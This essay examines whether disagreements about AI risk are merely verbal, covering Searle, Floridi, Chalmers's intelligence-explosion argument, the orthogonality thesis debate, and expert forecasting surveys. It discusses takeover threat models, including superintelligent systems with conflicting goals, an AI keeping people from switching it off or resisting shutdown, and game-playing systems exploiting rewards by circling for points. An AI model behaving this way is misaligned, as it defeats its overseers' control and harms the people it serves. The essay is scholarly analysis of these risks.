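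Floridi recognizes that these disputes can be verbal, and he criticizes other people for it. In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L.* (2015), he mocks two "churches". Singularitarians believe that a dangerous superintelligence is coming. AItheists, his word for people who deny that any computer could think, keep a list of things that computers can't do, which he calls "a conveniently movable target". He says that machines do more and more things better than us without thinking. If someone defines thinking as doing those things better than us, he wrote in 2022, "then we are having a linguistic debate".

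It's fair to take Floridi at his word and remove "thinking", "intelligence" and "true AI" from his argument. He then predicts that machines will do more and more tasks better than people, including some that people can't do at all. A Singularitarian could agree, and ask whether designing AI is one of those tasks. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, which Floridi quotes in full, depends on what a machine can do, with no mention of how it would feel or whether it would understand what it was doing. Floridi accepts that we would be in deep trouble if an ultraintelligence appeared, but he thinks knowing this is only as useful as knowing that we'd be in trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared.

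One of his reasons does concern performance. Growth that looks exponential often levels off, which he illustrates with a joke from *The Economist*. The average turkey weighed 13.2 pounds in 1929 and weighs over 30 now, so at this rate turkeys will be as big as people in 150 years and bigger than the planet within 6,000. He adds that Moore's law was already running into physical limits. This is a serious argument, and it doesn't depend on what he says about toasters. AI may yet level off, but since he published the argument in 2022, AI has gone from a minor help with programming to writing most of the leading labs' code. His dispute with the Singularitarians is therefore partly verbal and partly about when AI progress will level off.

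### Searle's "strong AI"

The philosopher John Searle introduced the term "strong AI" in 1980 and defined it much more carefully than most people who have used it since. He used it for the view that a computer running the right program would literally have a mind, and he used "weak AI" for the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. Searle rejected strong AI with a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules for matching symbols and passes back answers that any Chinese speaker would accept. He still doesn't understand a word, and Searle argued that a computer wouldn't either, because it too only follows rules for handling symbols.

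Philosophers still dispute this argument, but Searle grants that the answers that come out of the room are perfect. So even if he was right, it wouldn't follow that there is anything a computer can't do, and a machine could surpass us at everything without being strong AI in his sense. Other writers later began to use "strong AI" for a machine with human-level abilities, as in Floridi's list of synonyms. If one person then says that strong AI is impossible and another says that it will arrive by 2035, both could be right.

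Searle and Floridi had a quarrel of this kind. In a 2014 review, Searle attacked Floridi for believing in true AI. Floridi replied in The New York Review of Books, calling the review "astonishingly shallow and misguided". In his 2015 article, he wrote that he didn't believe in true AI and agreed with much of what Searle said about it. He thought Searle had read "better at accomplishing tasks" as "better at thinking". If he was right, they were arguing over whether machines think even though both believed they don't.

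The same review discussed *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about the dangers of advanced AI, and here the confusion was more serious. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) quotes Searle's argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligent computers would rise up and kill us only if they had a real motive to do so.
2. Nothing has real motives without consciousness.
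3. Computers aren't conscious.
4. So computers rising up by themselves are "not a real danger".

Searle accepted that behaviour is enough for many purposes. If a computer can fly a plane, he asked, who cares whether it is conscious? But he thought that if we are to fear a malicious machine, its malice has to be real.

Most replies to Searle have attacked the third step, but this argument fails at the first. Bostrom was worried about a very capable machine, not a malicious one. It would be very good at predicting the results of its actions and would choose whichever ones best served its goal, even if the goal left out something people need. He had written that his definition of superintelligence was "noncommittal" about conscious experience, and MIRI notes that Searle never mentions this. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, answered critics like Searle that he was worried about how good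 a machine might be at making decisions, not about "spooky emergent consciousness". Chalmers had made a similar point in 2010, writing that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly conscious or intelligent.

Searle's own example counts against his view. He argued that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, didn't literally play chess, because it wasn't conscious of playing. MIRI asks the reader to imagine being trapped on a giant chessboard with a robot knight that Deep Blue controls. You would care how good it was at winning, not whether it met the definition of a chess player. Software can already do harm without malice. In 2012, faulty trading programs cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes.

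Floridi took a similar step in a 2016 newspaper article, *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, where he wrote that a Turing machine has no understanding, consciousness or intuitions, and lacks the intelligence "even of a mouse". That may all be true, but it doesn't support the headline. He had other reasons for his conclusion, including his view that the real danger was people misusing their machines.

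Consciousness could also matter to the danger if a machine needs it to plan or understand other people well enough to be dangerous. MIRI concedes that nobody knows enough about consciousness to rule this out. If machines do need it, computers that can't be conscious would be limited in what they could do, and Searle would have a substantive reply to Bostrom. But the reply would be awkward for him, because the Chinese room argument assumes that a system can behave perfectly without understanding anything.

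Whether machines are conscious still matters, because it affects how we ought to treat them. It may also be one of the bedrock disputes that Chalmers describes, which people can't restate in more basic terms. But we can judge how dangerous a machine is without knowing whether it is conscious, just as we can with a bear.

### The pit of generality

At least one disagreement about generality would remain if people stopped using the word. In September 2021, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI safety, commented on a written debate between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He took Yudkowsky to believe that there is a "pit of generality", and that an AI that gets close enough to the edge is bound to fall in and improve catastrophically.

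The idea is that an AI below some threshold has to learn each field more or less separately. Past the threshold, whatever makes it good at one science also makes it good at the others, including the science of building AI, and it then improves itself very rapidly. Yudkowsky thought this was highly likely for an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann that had access to its own code and could test changed copies of itself. He was less sure about weaker systems, but thought the threshold might be below human level.

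Tallinn found the comparison with chimpanzees persuasive. As he put it, evolution took some "banana classifiers", tweaked them slightly, and soon there were rovers on Mars. But he was puzzled that humans seem to have stopped just short of runaway progress for at least ten thousand generations, when evolution would have favored anything that could multiply faster. He was also puzzled that AI took decades to get from the level of the weakest human players to that of the strongest in board games, which doesn't look like runaway progress. Yudkowsky replied that humans may not have got far enough for further progress to become easy, or that our building AI might be what runaway progress looks like. He accepted the slow climb in board games as the best argument for a relatively slow takeoff.

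They also agreed on a word for each stage. During the *slide*, AI improves quickly because people make it bigger or train it for longer. It then reaches the *edge*, and the *fall* follows. Yudkowsky could imagine the slide lasting months or even a couple of years, but he didn't expect the fall to take years. He also saw that the new words might cause trouble, because if everything went wrong one Tuesday, a gradualist could claim afterwards that the slide had begun in 2011 with DeepMind.

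On the other side, Tallinn thought that Ngo, Christiano and many others might accept the pit as a description of the distant limit but expected a slow, messy descent with many chances to steer. As Soares understood Ngo's view, the success of language models seemed to be evidence against a single "deeply general" core of intelligence that makes the decisive difference.

The breadth that impressed Chen's group doesn't settle this, because developers train language models on writing from every science at once. A model may be good at both chemistry and law because it learned each from millions of pages, not because skill at one brought skill at the other. Tallinn raised a reason to expect this difference between models and people. The human genome fits in less than a gigabyte, far too little to hold a separate skill for every task, so evolution had to produce brains that could learn almost anything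 from scratch, whereas a large neural network has room for many separate skills. Yudkowsky thought it would take something like a miracle for this to make AI safe, but he didn't dismiss the possibility that a powerful AI would generalise less than people do.

LeCun expects skill at programming and mathematics to bring very little skill at dealing with the physical world. If Yudkowsky is right, this can't stay true for long once AI passes the threshold. Developers could look for early signs by leaving most of one science out of several models' training and measuring how much material each model needs to catch up. If stronger models need only slightly less than weaker ones, each field is still mostly separate. A sudden, large drop from one model to the next would be evidence for a threshold, however people define "general".

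## Can an argument about AI risk fail because a word changes its meaning?

A doctor tells a patient to stay off drugs. Aspirin is a drug. So the doctor has told the patient to stay off aspirin.

Each premise of this argument is true in some sense of "drug", but no single sense makes both true. Aspirin isn't a drug if the word means an illegal substance, and the doctor never said to avoid drugs if it means a medicine. Philosophers call this change in a word's meaning within a single argument *equivocation*. Unlike talking past each other, it doesn't require two people, and everyone who hears the argument may agree with it. The conclusion could still be true, since the doctor might have banned aspirin on another occasion, but the argument gives no reason to believe it.

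Max Daniel criticized the claim that AI is easy to improve because code is easy to edit, partly on the grounds that a word in the argument changes its meaning. The word "intelligence" matters more, because the two best-known arguments about advanced AI depend on it. One concludes that machines will far surpass us, and the other that they could wipe us out. One can test either argument by asking whether a single sense of "intelligence" makes every premise true.

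### Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) broke Good's argument into steps so that opponents could say which one they rejected. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for superintelligence.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
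3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each step also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers didn't count every obstacle to superintelligence as a defeater, because the argument's conclusion would then be only that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it.

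Good's idea supports the third step. Suppose people build an AI+ that is 10% more intelligent than they are. It is also a better designer, so it can build a system 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, 49 generations are enough, because 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107.

This relies on the proportionality thesis, under which each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in design ability. If the gains instead halve with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines never get more than about 21% above the human level.

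"Intelligence" must mean the same thing throughout the third step. The quality that the AI+ has more of must also be the one that makes it a better designer and the one that its successor has more of. If the AI+ is more intelligent only in that it does better in exams, it may be no better at designing machines. If it is better at designing machines, but the machines it builds are better only at forecasting the weather, the process stops with them.

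In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that Chalmers equivocated when he defended the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had pointed out that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in results, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing intelligent machines. So the example shows the effects of design ability, but the thesis is about intelligence.

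Thorstad adds that Chalmers can't save the example by talking about design ability throughout. It isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the gap between Turing and an average person was small. The example also comes from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas.

Thorstad is right about the example. AI systems can now do some of the work of designing AI, so machines can have design ability, but this doesn't show that the ability will keep growing in proportion. The argument itself is stronger than the example, because Chalmers also gave a version that doesn't use the word "intelligence".

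### What grows, and on what scale?

Thorstad mostly objects to the amount of growth that an intelligence explosion would require. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence exists and that machines may come close to matching ours. But he doubts that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude greater than ours.

Even "accelerating" has two meanings here. A quantity that goes from 1 to 2 to 4 grows by a larger amount each time but always by 100%, so exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms but not in relative terms. It can also be slow. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and if it doubled every two years, it would still take 20 years.

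Many models of an intelligence explosion therefore use *hyperbolic* growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad compares this with a 1960 model that predicted an infinite world population by 2026. World population had also been growing at a rising rate, but by 2019 the United Nations was projecting that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

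It's also unclear what the unit of intelligence would be. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad doubts that this makes sense. He cites research on chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in performance.

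But the chess result depends on the scale. Under the Elo ratings used in chess, a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten points for each one the opponent scores, and a player with an 800-point lead should score about a hundred. So a program whose rating rises by 400 points every decade improves linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent. Chalmers anticipated this problem, writing that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, such as its logarithm. So he limited the argument to measures that roughly match our intuitive judgments.

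A better solution is to use a scale that measures how good a system is at building its successor, because the argument depends on that ability. Chess ratings and transistor counts don't measure it.

Thorstad's other objections don't depend on the scale in this way. For example, he argues that progress gets harder with time, an objection Phil Goetz also made to Yudkowsky. Thorstad cites an estimate that research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014.

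*Rebooting the singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025) replies to critics like Thorstad by separating a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. A reader of Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's post questioned what they were counting when they assumed that doubling effective computing power would double the number of AI researchers, since doubling a model's thinking time doesn't make its answers twice as good. One of the two replied that the copies would be working on different tasks, so accuracy on a single task was the wrong measure.

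The author then imagined copying a talented researcher called Ava. This might add more to a laboratory than hiring the same number of new people, since each round of hiring draws on weaker candidates. The reader agreed that a few copies of Ava would help in proportion to their number, but thought that a company made up only of Avas would be a "groupthink factory". Their disagreement had shifted from what to count to how quickly extra copies lose their value, which is an empirical question.

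### The orthogonality thesis

Even if machines become far more intelligent than us, they might treat us well. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung (2024) describes the intuition behind this hope before arguing against it. The intuition is that smarter people tend to be better at reasoning and learning, and that this should include reasoning and learning about morality. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has observed that very few of the great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported the Nazis.

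The usual answer is the *orthogonality thesis*, which Bostrom named in 2012. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. Intelligence and final goals are called "orthogonal", meaning at right angles, because they are like the two axes of a graph, where a point's position on one doesn't determine its position on the other. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make paperclips turns the whole world into paperclips, including us.

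*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) defends the thesis by describing how such a machine could work. Suppose a system can correctly answer the factual question of how many paperclips each possible action would lead to. If an engineer connects these answers to the system's controls so that it always takes the action with the highest number, the result is a very capable machine whose only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips.

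This shows at most that such a machine is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that writers on AI risk defend this modest claim and then rely on a stronger one, which makes hostile AI seem more likely than they have shown. If so, they equivocate on "can". Aaronson also objects to a stronger claim. In *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, Bentham's Bulldog (2023) quotes him as saying that if you accept the "practical version" of the thesis, you can't regard education as a way to make people morally better. But education might improve people because they already care about one another to some degree, and still not improve a paperclip maker.

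### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the case for existential risk (here, the risk of human extinction) to two premises and a conclusion:

1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

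They accept both premises as the people who use them explain them. But Bostrom describes superintelligence as greatly exceeding people "in virtually all domains of interest", whereas in the orthogonality thesis he takes intelligence to be roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, or finding good means to a given end. Müller and Cannon call these *general* and *instrumental* intelligence. (By "general" they mean the kind of intelligence people have, which LeCun would not have called general.) As with "drug", they find that no choice of meanings works:

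| "Intelligence" in the claim about control | "Intelligence" in the orthogonality thesis | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| General | Instrumental | Both premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow |
| General | General | The orthogonality thesis is no longer credible |
| Instrumental | Instrumental | It's no longer clear why the AI would be a threat to humanity |

If both premises are about general intelligence, the argument has a problem. People can think about their goals, decide they are bad and change them, so a machine that greatly exceeded us in every domain should be able to do the same.

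If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the AI might be no more dangerous than a chess program, which plays far better than we do but has no information about anything beyond the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to reason about things outside the game, such as the fact that it can't win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may choose to lose a battle to win the war. They see no reason why a machine that had learned to think like the general wouldn't also question its own goals.

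They illustrate this with a vastly improved version of AlphaGo. On the usual account, it could work out that robbing a bank would pay for a bribe to its opponent, or that killing all humans would improve its chances, but it supposedly couldn't work out that some things are more important than winning at Go. "The line seems to be arbitrary," they write. They still accept that a powerful AI with only instrumental intelligence could cause very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

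After the paper appeared, Cannon posted *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* on LessWrong, hoping readers there would catch anything the two of them had missed.

### Can one meaning carry both premises?

Häggström (2021) replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He also found an ambiguity in Müller and Cannon's argument, which sorts the Go machine's possible thoughts into "accessible" and "not accessible". "Accessible" could mean that the machine can consider whether a thought is true, or that it can come to believe the thought. A superintelligence could consider any thought that we can. But intelligence protects against false beliefs, so a more intelligent machine would find it harder to believe that the moon is made of green cheese.

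Whether the machine would come to believe that killing everyone is bad therefore depends on what "bad" means. If it means that the killing would add to the world's suffering or break the Ten Commandments, the machine could recognize that this is true and still kill everyone, because it only wants to win at Go.

Häggström also explains why thinking about a goal would seldom change it. Suppose a paperclip maker wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its only standard is the number of paperclips that would result, so it will normally keep its goal. In an exception he describes, a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offers 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The paperclip maker would then change its goal because doing so would result in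 more paperclips.

Dung separates moral understanding from moral motivation in the same way. A superintelligence might write the best papers on ethics and still have no motivation to act on their conclusions.

The weakest part of Häggström's reply is his answer to the biologist Patrik Lindenfors, who asked why the machine couldn't simply realise that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström said that if it changed its goal for that reason, making paperclips had never been its final goal. This comes close to the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, because no change of goal could count against the theory. He admits that the answer has "a bit of circularity to it", since it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal.

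He also concedes that the argument would fail if three disputed views in moral philosophy were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that anyone who knows them will act on them. Even then, we might not be safe, because if the objective truth were that only pleasure matters, a superintelligence might turn our bodies into something better at feeling it.

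Dung thinks the third of these views, a strong form of *internalism*, offers less protection than it seems to. Some people can talk expertly about right and wrong without feeling any urge to do what is right. Strong internalists usually say that such people aren't making genuine moral judgments. They could say the same of a machine that says "killing is wrong" while turning people into paperclips, but the machine would be just as dangerous.

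One meaning of "intelligence" does seem to work in both premises. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". A chess program has very little of this ability, because it works in only one environment. A machine with far more of it than we have could succeed at persuasion, programming and long-term planning, and could probably keep people from switching it off. It could also think about ethics, if only to predict what people will do. But the definition doesn't imply that thinking about ethics would change the machine's goals. Müller and Cannon are right that it could reflect on its goals, but their objection works only if it would then adopt better ones.

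So the charge of equivocation fails against the best version of the argument. Müller and Cannon's question about where the machine's thinking would stop still needs an answer, because real machines may not be as single-minded as the paperclip maker. Dung draws evidence from reinforcement learning, where developers choose the reward separately from how good the system becomes at earning it. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles forever because this earned points, though it was a senseless way to play.

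Dung leaves it open whether developers could use just any reward to train a system that handles a wide range of difficult real-world tasks. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation may be closely connected to learning to respond to its other features. If so, developers might be unable to remove a system's responsiveness to moral features without damaging its responsiveness to the rest. This is a question about how learning works, which experiments could investigate.

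### Can one do without a definition?

After Chalmers presented his argument in a talk, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for the technology think tank IEET, complained that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Pigliucci called this "a pretty grave sin" in philosophy.

Yudkowsky takes nearly the opposite view. He imagines early scientists asking why fire is hot. If someone asks what they mean by "fire", they should point to the bright, hot stuff coming out of the sticks. If they instead defined fire as the release of phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, they would be putting a wrong theory of fire into the definition. Similarly, Yudkowsky is content to start by describing intelligence as the "smartish stuff coming out of brains" that lets people play chess, price bonds, invent guns and work out gravity. If a machine had enough of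 it to build a vast structure around a star, he says, it would hardly matter whether we called the machine intelligent.

He also shows how a precise definition can mislead. One writer defined self-improvement as an increase in an isolated system's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would produce the system. This provably grows only as the logarithm of time, which is extremely slow. But a machine could invent powerful technologies without improving itself in this sense, so taking the proof to rule out an intelligence explosion would be equivocating on "self-improvement".

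Yudkowsky is right that people can investigate something before they know how to define it, but an argument for an intelligence explosion needs more than examples of intelligence. His examples cover several abilities that often occur together in people, and a machine may have some of them without the others. If someone shows that AI is getting better at programming and concludes that it will get better at winning wars, using the word "intelligence" for both abilities can hide the jump from one to the other. Yudkowsky also defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning skill at bringing about preferred outcomes in many fields without wasting resources. He admits that this definition may not suit the subject, because it corresponds poorly to anything in the historical record.

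### The argument without the word

Chalmers's version of the argument without the word "intelligence" refers to two abilities, G and H. G has to be self-amplifying, meaning that any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. He suggests that G could be programming ability. H is whatever ability we care about, such as the ability to do science or wage war.

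H doesn't have to grow as fast as G, as long as a large enough increase in G will produce any given increase in H. If G grows by 10% each generation and has to grow a thousandfold for H to grow a hundredfold, the hundredfold increase in H takes 73 generations, instead of the 49 it would take if H kept pace with G. The systems with more G don't need more H themselves, as long as they can build others that have it. For example, a system that was no good at war might still design one that was.

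The case for existential risk can use the same method. Here, "design skill" means skill at designing AI systems, and "practical power" means the ability to achieve goals in the world even when people try to prevent it.

1. People can build an AI system with more design skill than they have.
2. Such a system can build a successor with more design skill than its own, by at least the same ratio, and this can continue for dozens of generations.
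3. Systems with enough design skill will have far more practical power than people do, or will build systems that have it.
4. Practical power doesn't guarantee good goals, and there is a substantial chance that the systems people train, or their successors, will have goals that conflict with human survival.
5. So, absent defeaters, there is a substantial chance that AI systems will have both the power to wipe us out and a reason to do it.

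The second premise, the proportionality thesis for design skill, needs evidence most. Existing measurements of AI's help with research don't test it, because people still do part of the work and the measurements cover only a few generations of models. A better test would give successive models the same hardware, have each one build a successor without human help, and measure the ratio of each successor's design skill to its builder's. If the ratio kept falling, the process might level off, as it does when gains halve.

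But even if the second premise is false, the conclusion could still be true if design skill only slightly above ours were enough to produce overwhelming practical power. The third premise would then need much stronger evidence, because the phrase "far more intelligent than people" would no longer make it seem obvious.

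## How much of the disagreement comes from wording, according to surveys and structured debates?

Hanson and Yudkowsky talked past each other about "recursive", and Christiano and Yudkowsky about "slow", but a few well-known exchanges can't show how much of the disagreement in general comes from wording. One way to find out is to ask many people about the same thing in different words. Another is to settle the definitions and see who still disagrees. Researchers have done some of both, though usually for other reasons.

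### Every task or every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Of these, 1,714 estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 answered a similar question about every *occupation*. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption, and excluded cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

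If machines can do every task, they can do every task in a surgeon's working day. So machines should master the last occupation no later than the last task. The researchers' forecasts had it the other way round, by decades, as they had in two earlier surveys:

| Survey | 50% chance of every task | 50% chance of every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
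| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) first reported the gap between the two forecast dates, based on a survey of 352 researchers. The gap remained even after both forecasts became much earlier between 2022 and 2023.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause. The researchers surveyed may have been inconsistent. The survey often gave different versions of a question to different random groups, so individuals didn't necessarily contradict themselves. But random groups of this size should hold similar views, so many people would probably have given inconsistent answers if they had seen both versions.

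Another possibility is that the researchers had two different events in mind. They may have taken "task" to mean a short, self-contained piece of work, like folding laundry (one of 39 specific tasks in the survey), and "occupation" to mean years of odd cases, difficult customers and responsibility for mistakes. A researcher who says 2047 for tasks and another who says 2116 for occupations could then agree about what machines will be able to do at every date in between. This explanation works only if many people read "every task" as "every task of the usual sort", because the definition covered every task, and dealing with odd cases is also a task.

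The introductions to the questions also differed, since only the one about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This can't explain much of the gap. The forecast for tasks reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, so it should be roughly 30% in 2037, when the forecast for occupations is only 10%. For possible disruption to account for that difference, researchers would have to expect about a two-in-three chance that some disaster would stop the work within 14 years.

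The other difference looks like a more promising explanation. Before the question about all occupations, people gave dates for automating truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Unlike the people who answered about tasks, they had just been thinking about the hardest case.

The same survey also compared two ways of asking about a milestone with the definition unchanged. Half of the researchers gave the number of years until the chance of the milestone reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within a certain number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For machines that can do every task, the first group's forecast reached 50% after 17 years and the second group's after 34. Changing "task" to "occupation" had a larger effect, lengthening the forecast from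 24 years to 93 with both formats combined.

The 93-year figure is also less reliable than it looks. Many people in the second group never gave a date or probability for anything more than 50 years away. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves, so the figure depends partly on the shape of the curve.

Wording made less difference to forecasts of disaster. Grace and colleagues asked three similar questions about whether AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and the share of people who gave more than 10% ranged from 41% to 51%. Wording may affect people with less background much more. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on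 how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events.

The survey also asked about the argument that once AI does nearly all research, an intelligence explosion could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median researcher gave an "even chance" that this argument was broadly correct. But the median researcher gave a 20% chance that progress would be dramatically faster within two years of machines being able to do every task, and a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession by then. These answers can all be consistent, because the time spans and thresholds differ. Still, a journalist who cited only one of them could honestly report either that researchers think an intelligence explosion is as likely as not or that they think it's unlikely.

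This evidence doesn't measure verbal disputes directly. In a framing effect, people answer two equivalent questions differently, and no word has to change its meaning. But framing effects can make a disagreement look bigger than it is. If one expert says 17 years and another says 34, the whole gap may come from how the question was phrased. Different definitions can have the same effect. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), based on a 2019 survey, counted machines as human-level if they beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. That is a lower standard than the "every task" used by Grace and colleagues, so a difference between its dates and theirs wouldn't have to mean that anyone had changed their mind.

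### Eight weeks of argument about one definition

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023, for which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger from AI. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments) and two subject experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

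All participants forecast the same event, an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. It was defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy of less than $1 trillion a year. The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed this to how politicians and the public were responding to AI, rather than to anything the sceptics had said.

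Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since participants' summaries of the other side's best arguments closely matched what that side had written. The two groups also didn't disagree mainly about the next few years. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring them closer together. The best one was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by around 5%. Most of that change would come from the concerned side becoming less worried if METR didn't find these abilities.

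Some of this may still be verbal, since two people can read the same carefully written question differently. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of "Will an AI resist being shut down?" Someone who expects dangerous AI may picture a system that defies powerful governments, while a sceptic may picture one that only technically meets the question's conditions. If so, they were estimating how worrying different events would be, and the 5% figure partly reflects that difference.

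The groups came closer on some measures when the question covered more kinds of harm or more time:

| What AI causes | Concerned median | Sceptical median | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 20 | 167 |
| Deaths of over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 31 | 32 |
| Any of a list of very bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27 | 4.6 |
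| Any of the same list within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 10 | 1.3 |

The list included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average wellbeing to below 4 out of 10. With the wider definition, the ratio between the groups fell from 167 to 4.6, but the difference in percentage points increased. Only the longer time span brought the groups closer on both measures.

The original dispute was still substantive, because the two groups shared one definition of existential catastrophe and disagreed about how likely it was. But the table shows how easily people like them could have a verbal dispute, or a merely verbal agreement, if nobody defined "catastrophe". A sceptic thinking of the next thousand years and a concerned participant thinking of this century could both put the chance of AI going terribly wrong at about one in three, yet have very different ideas about how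 urgent the problem is.

Something similar happened with "powerful AI", which the project defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The sceptics gave a 90% chance of it by 2100 and the concerned group 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics argued that the last few percent could include many important tasks, and that AI would still need physical abilities. Part of the 405-year gap may come from the question itself, because some sceptics expected people and AI to merge gradually, which didn't fit the answer options well.

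The question of whether world output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070 left much less room for interpretation. Forecasters in the concerned group put the probability between 15% and 75%, while the sceptics put it between 0.1% and 11.2%. The two ranges don't overlap, which is strong evidence of a substantive disagreement.

The project shows that intelligent people can understand each other, share a definition and still give estimates more than a hundredfold apart. But it included only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, so we can't infer from it how much of the wider argument about AI is substantive.

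### A percentage of what?

Wording also caused a problem in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's recurring survey of experts and superforecasters. In 2025 the survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each description best matched what had happened. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the institute had reported this predicted share of the panel as a 23% *chance* of rapid progress.

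Those are different claims. Suppose every panellist is sure that progress will be moderate but that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. The average answer is then 23%, although nobody expects rapid progress. The institute accepted the criticism and corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The experts' answers hadn't changed, but anyone who had disputed the "23% chance" was disputing a forecast the experts never made.

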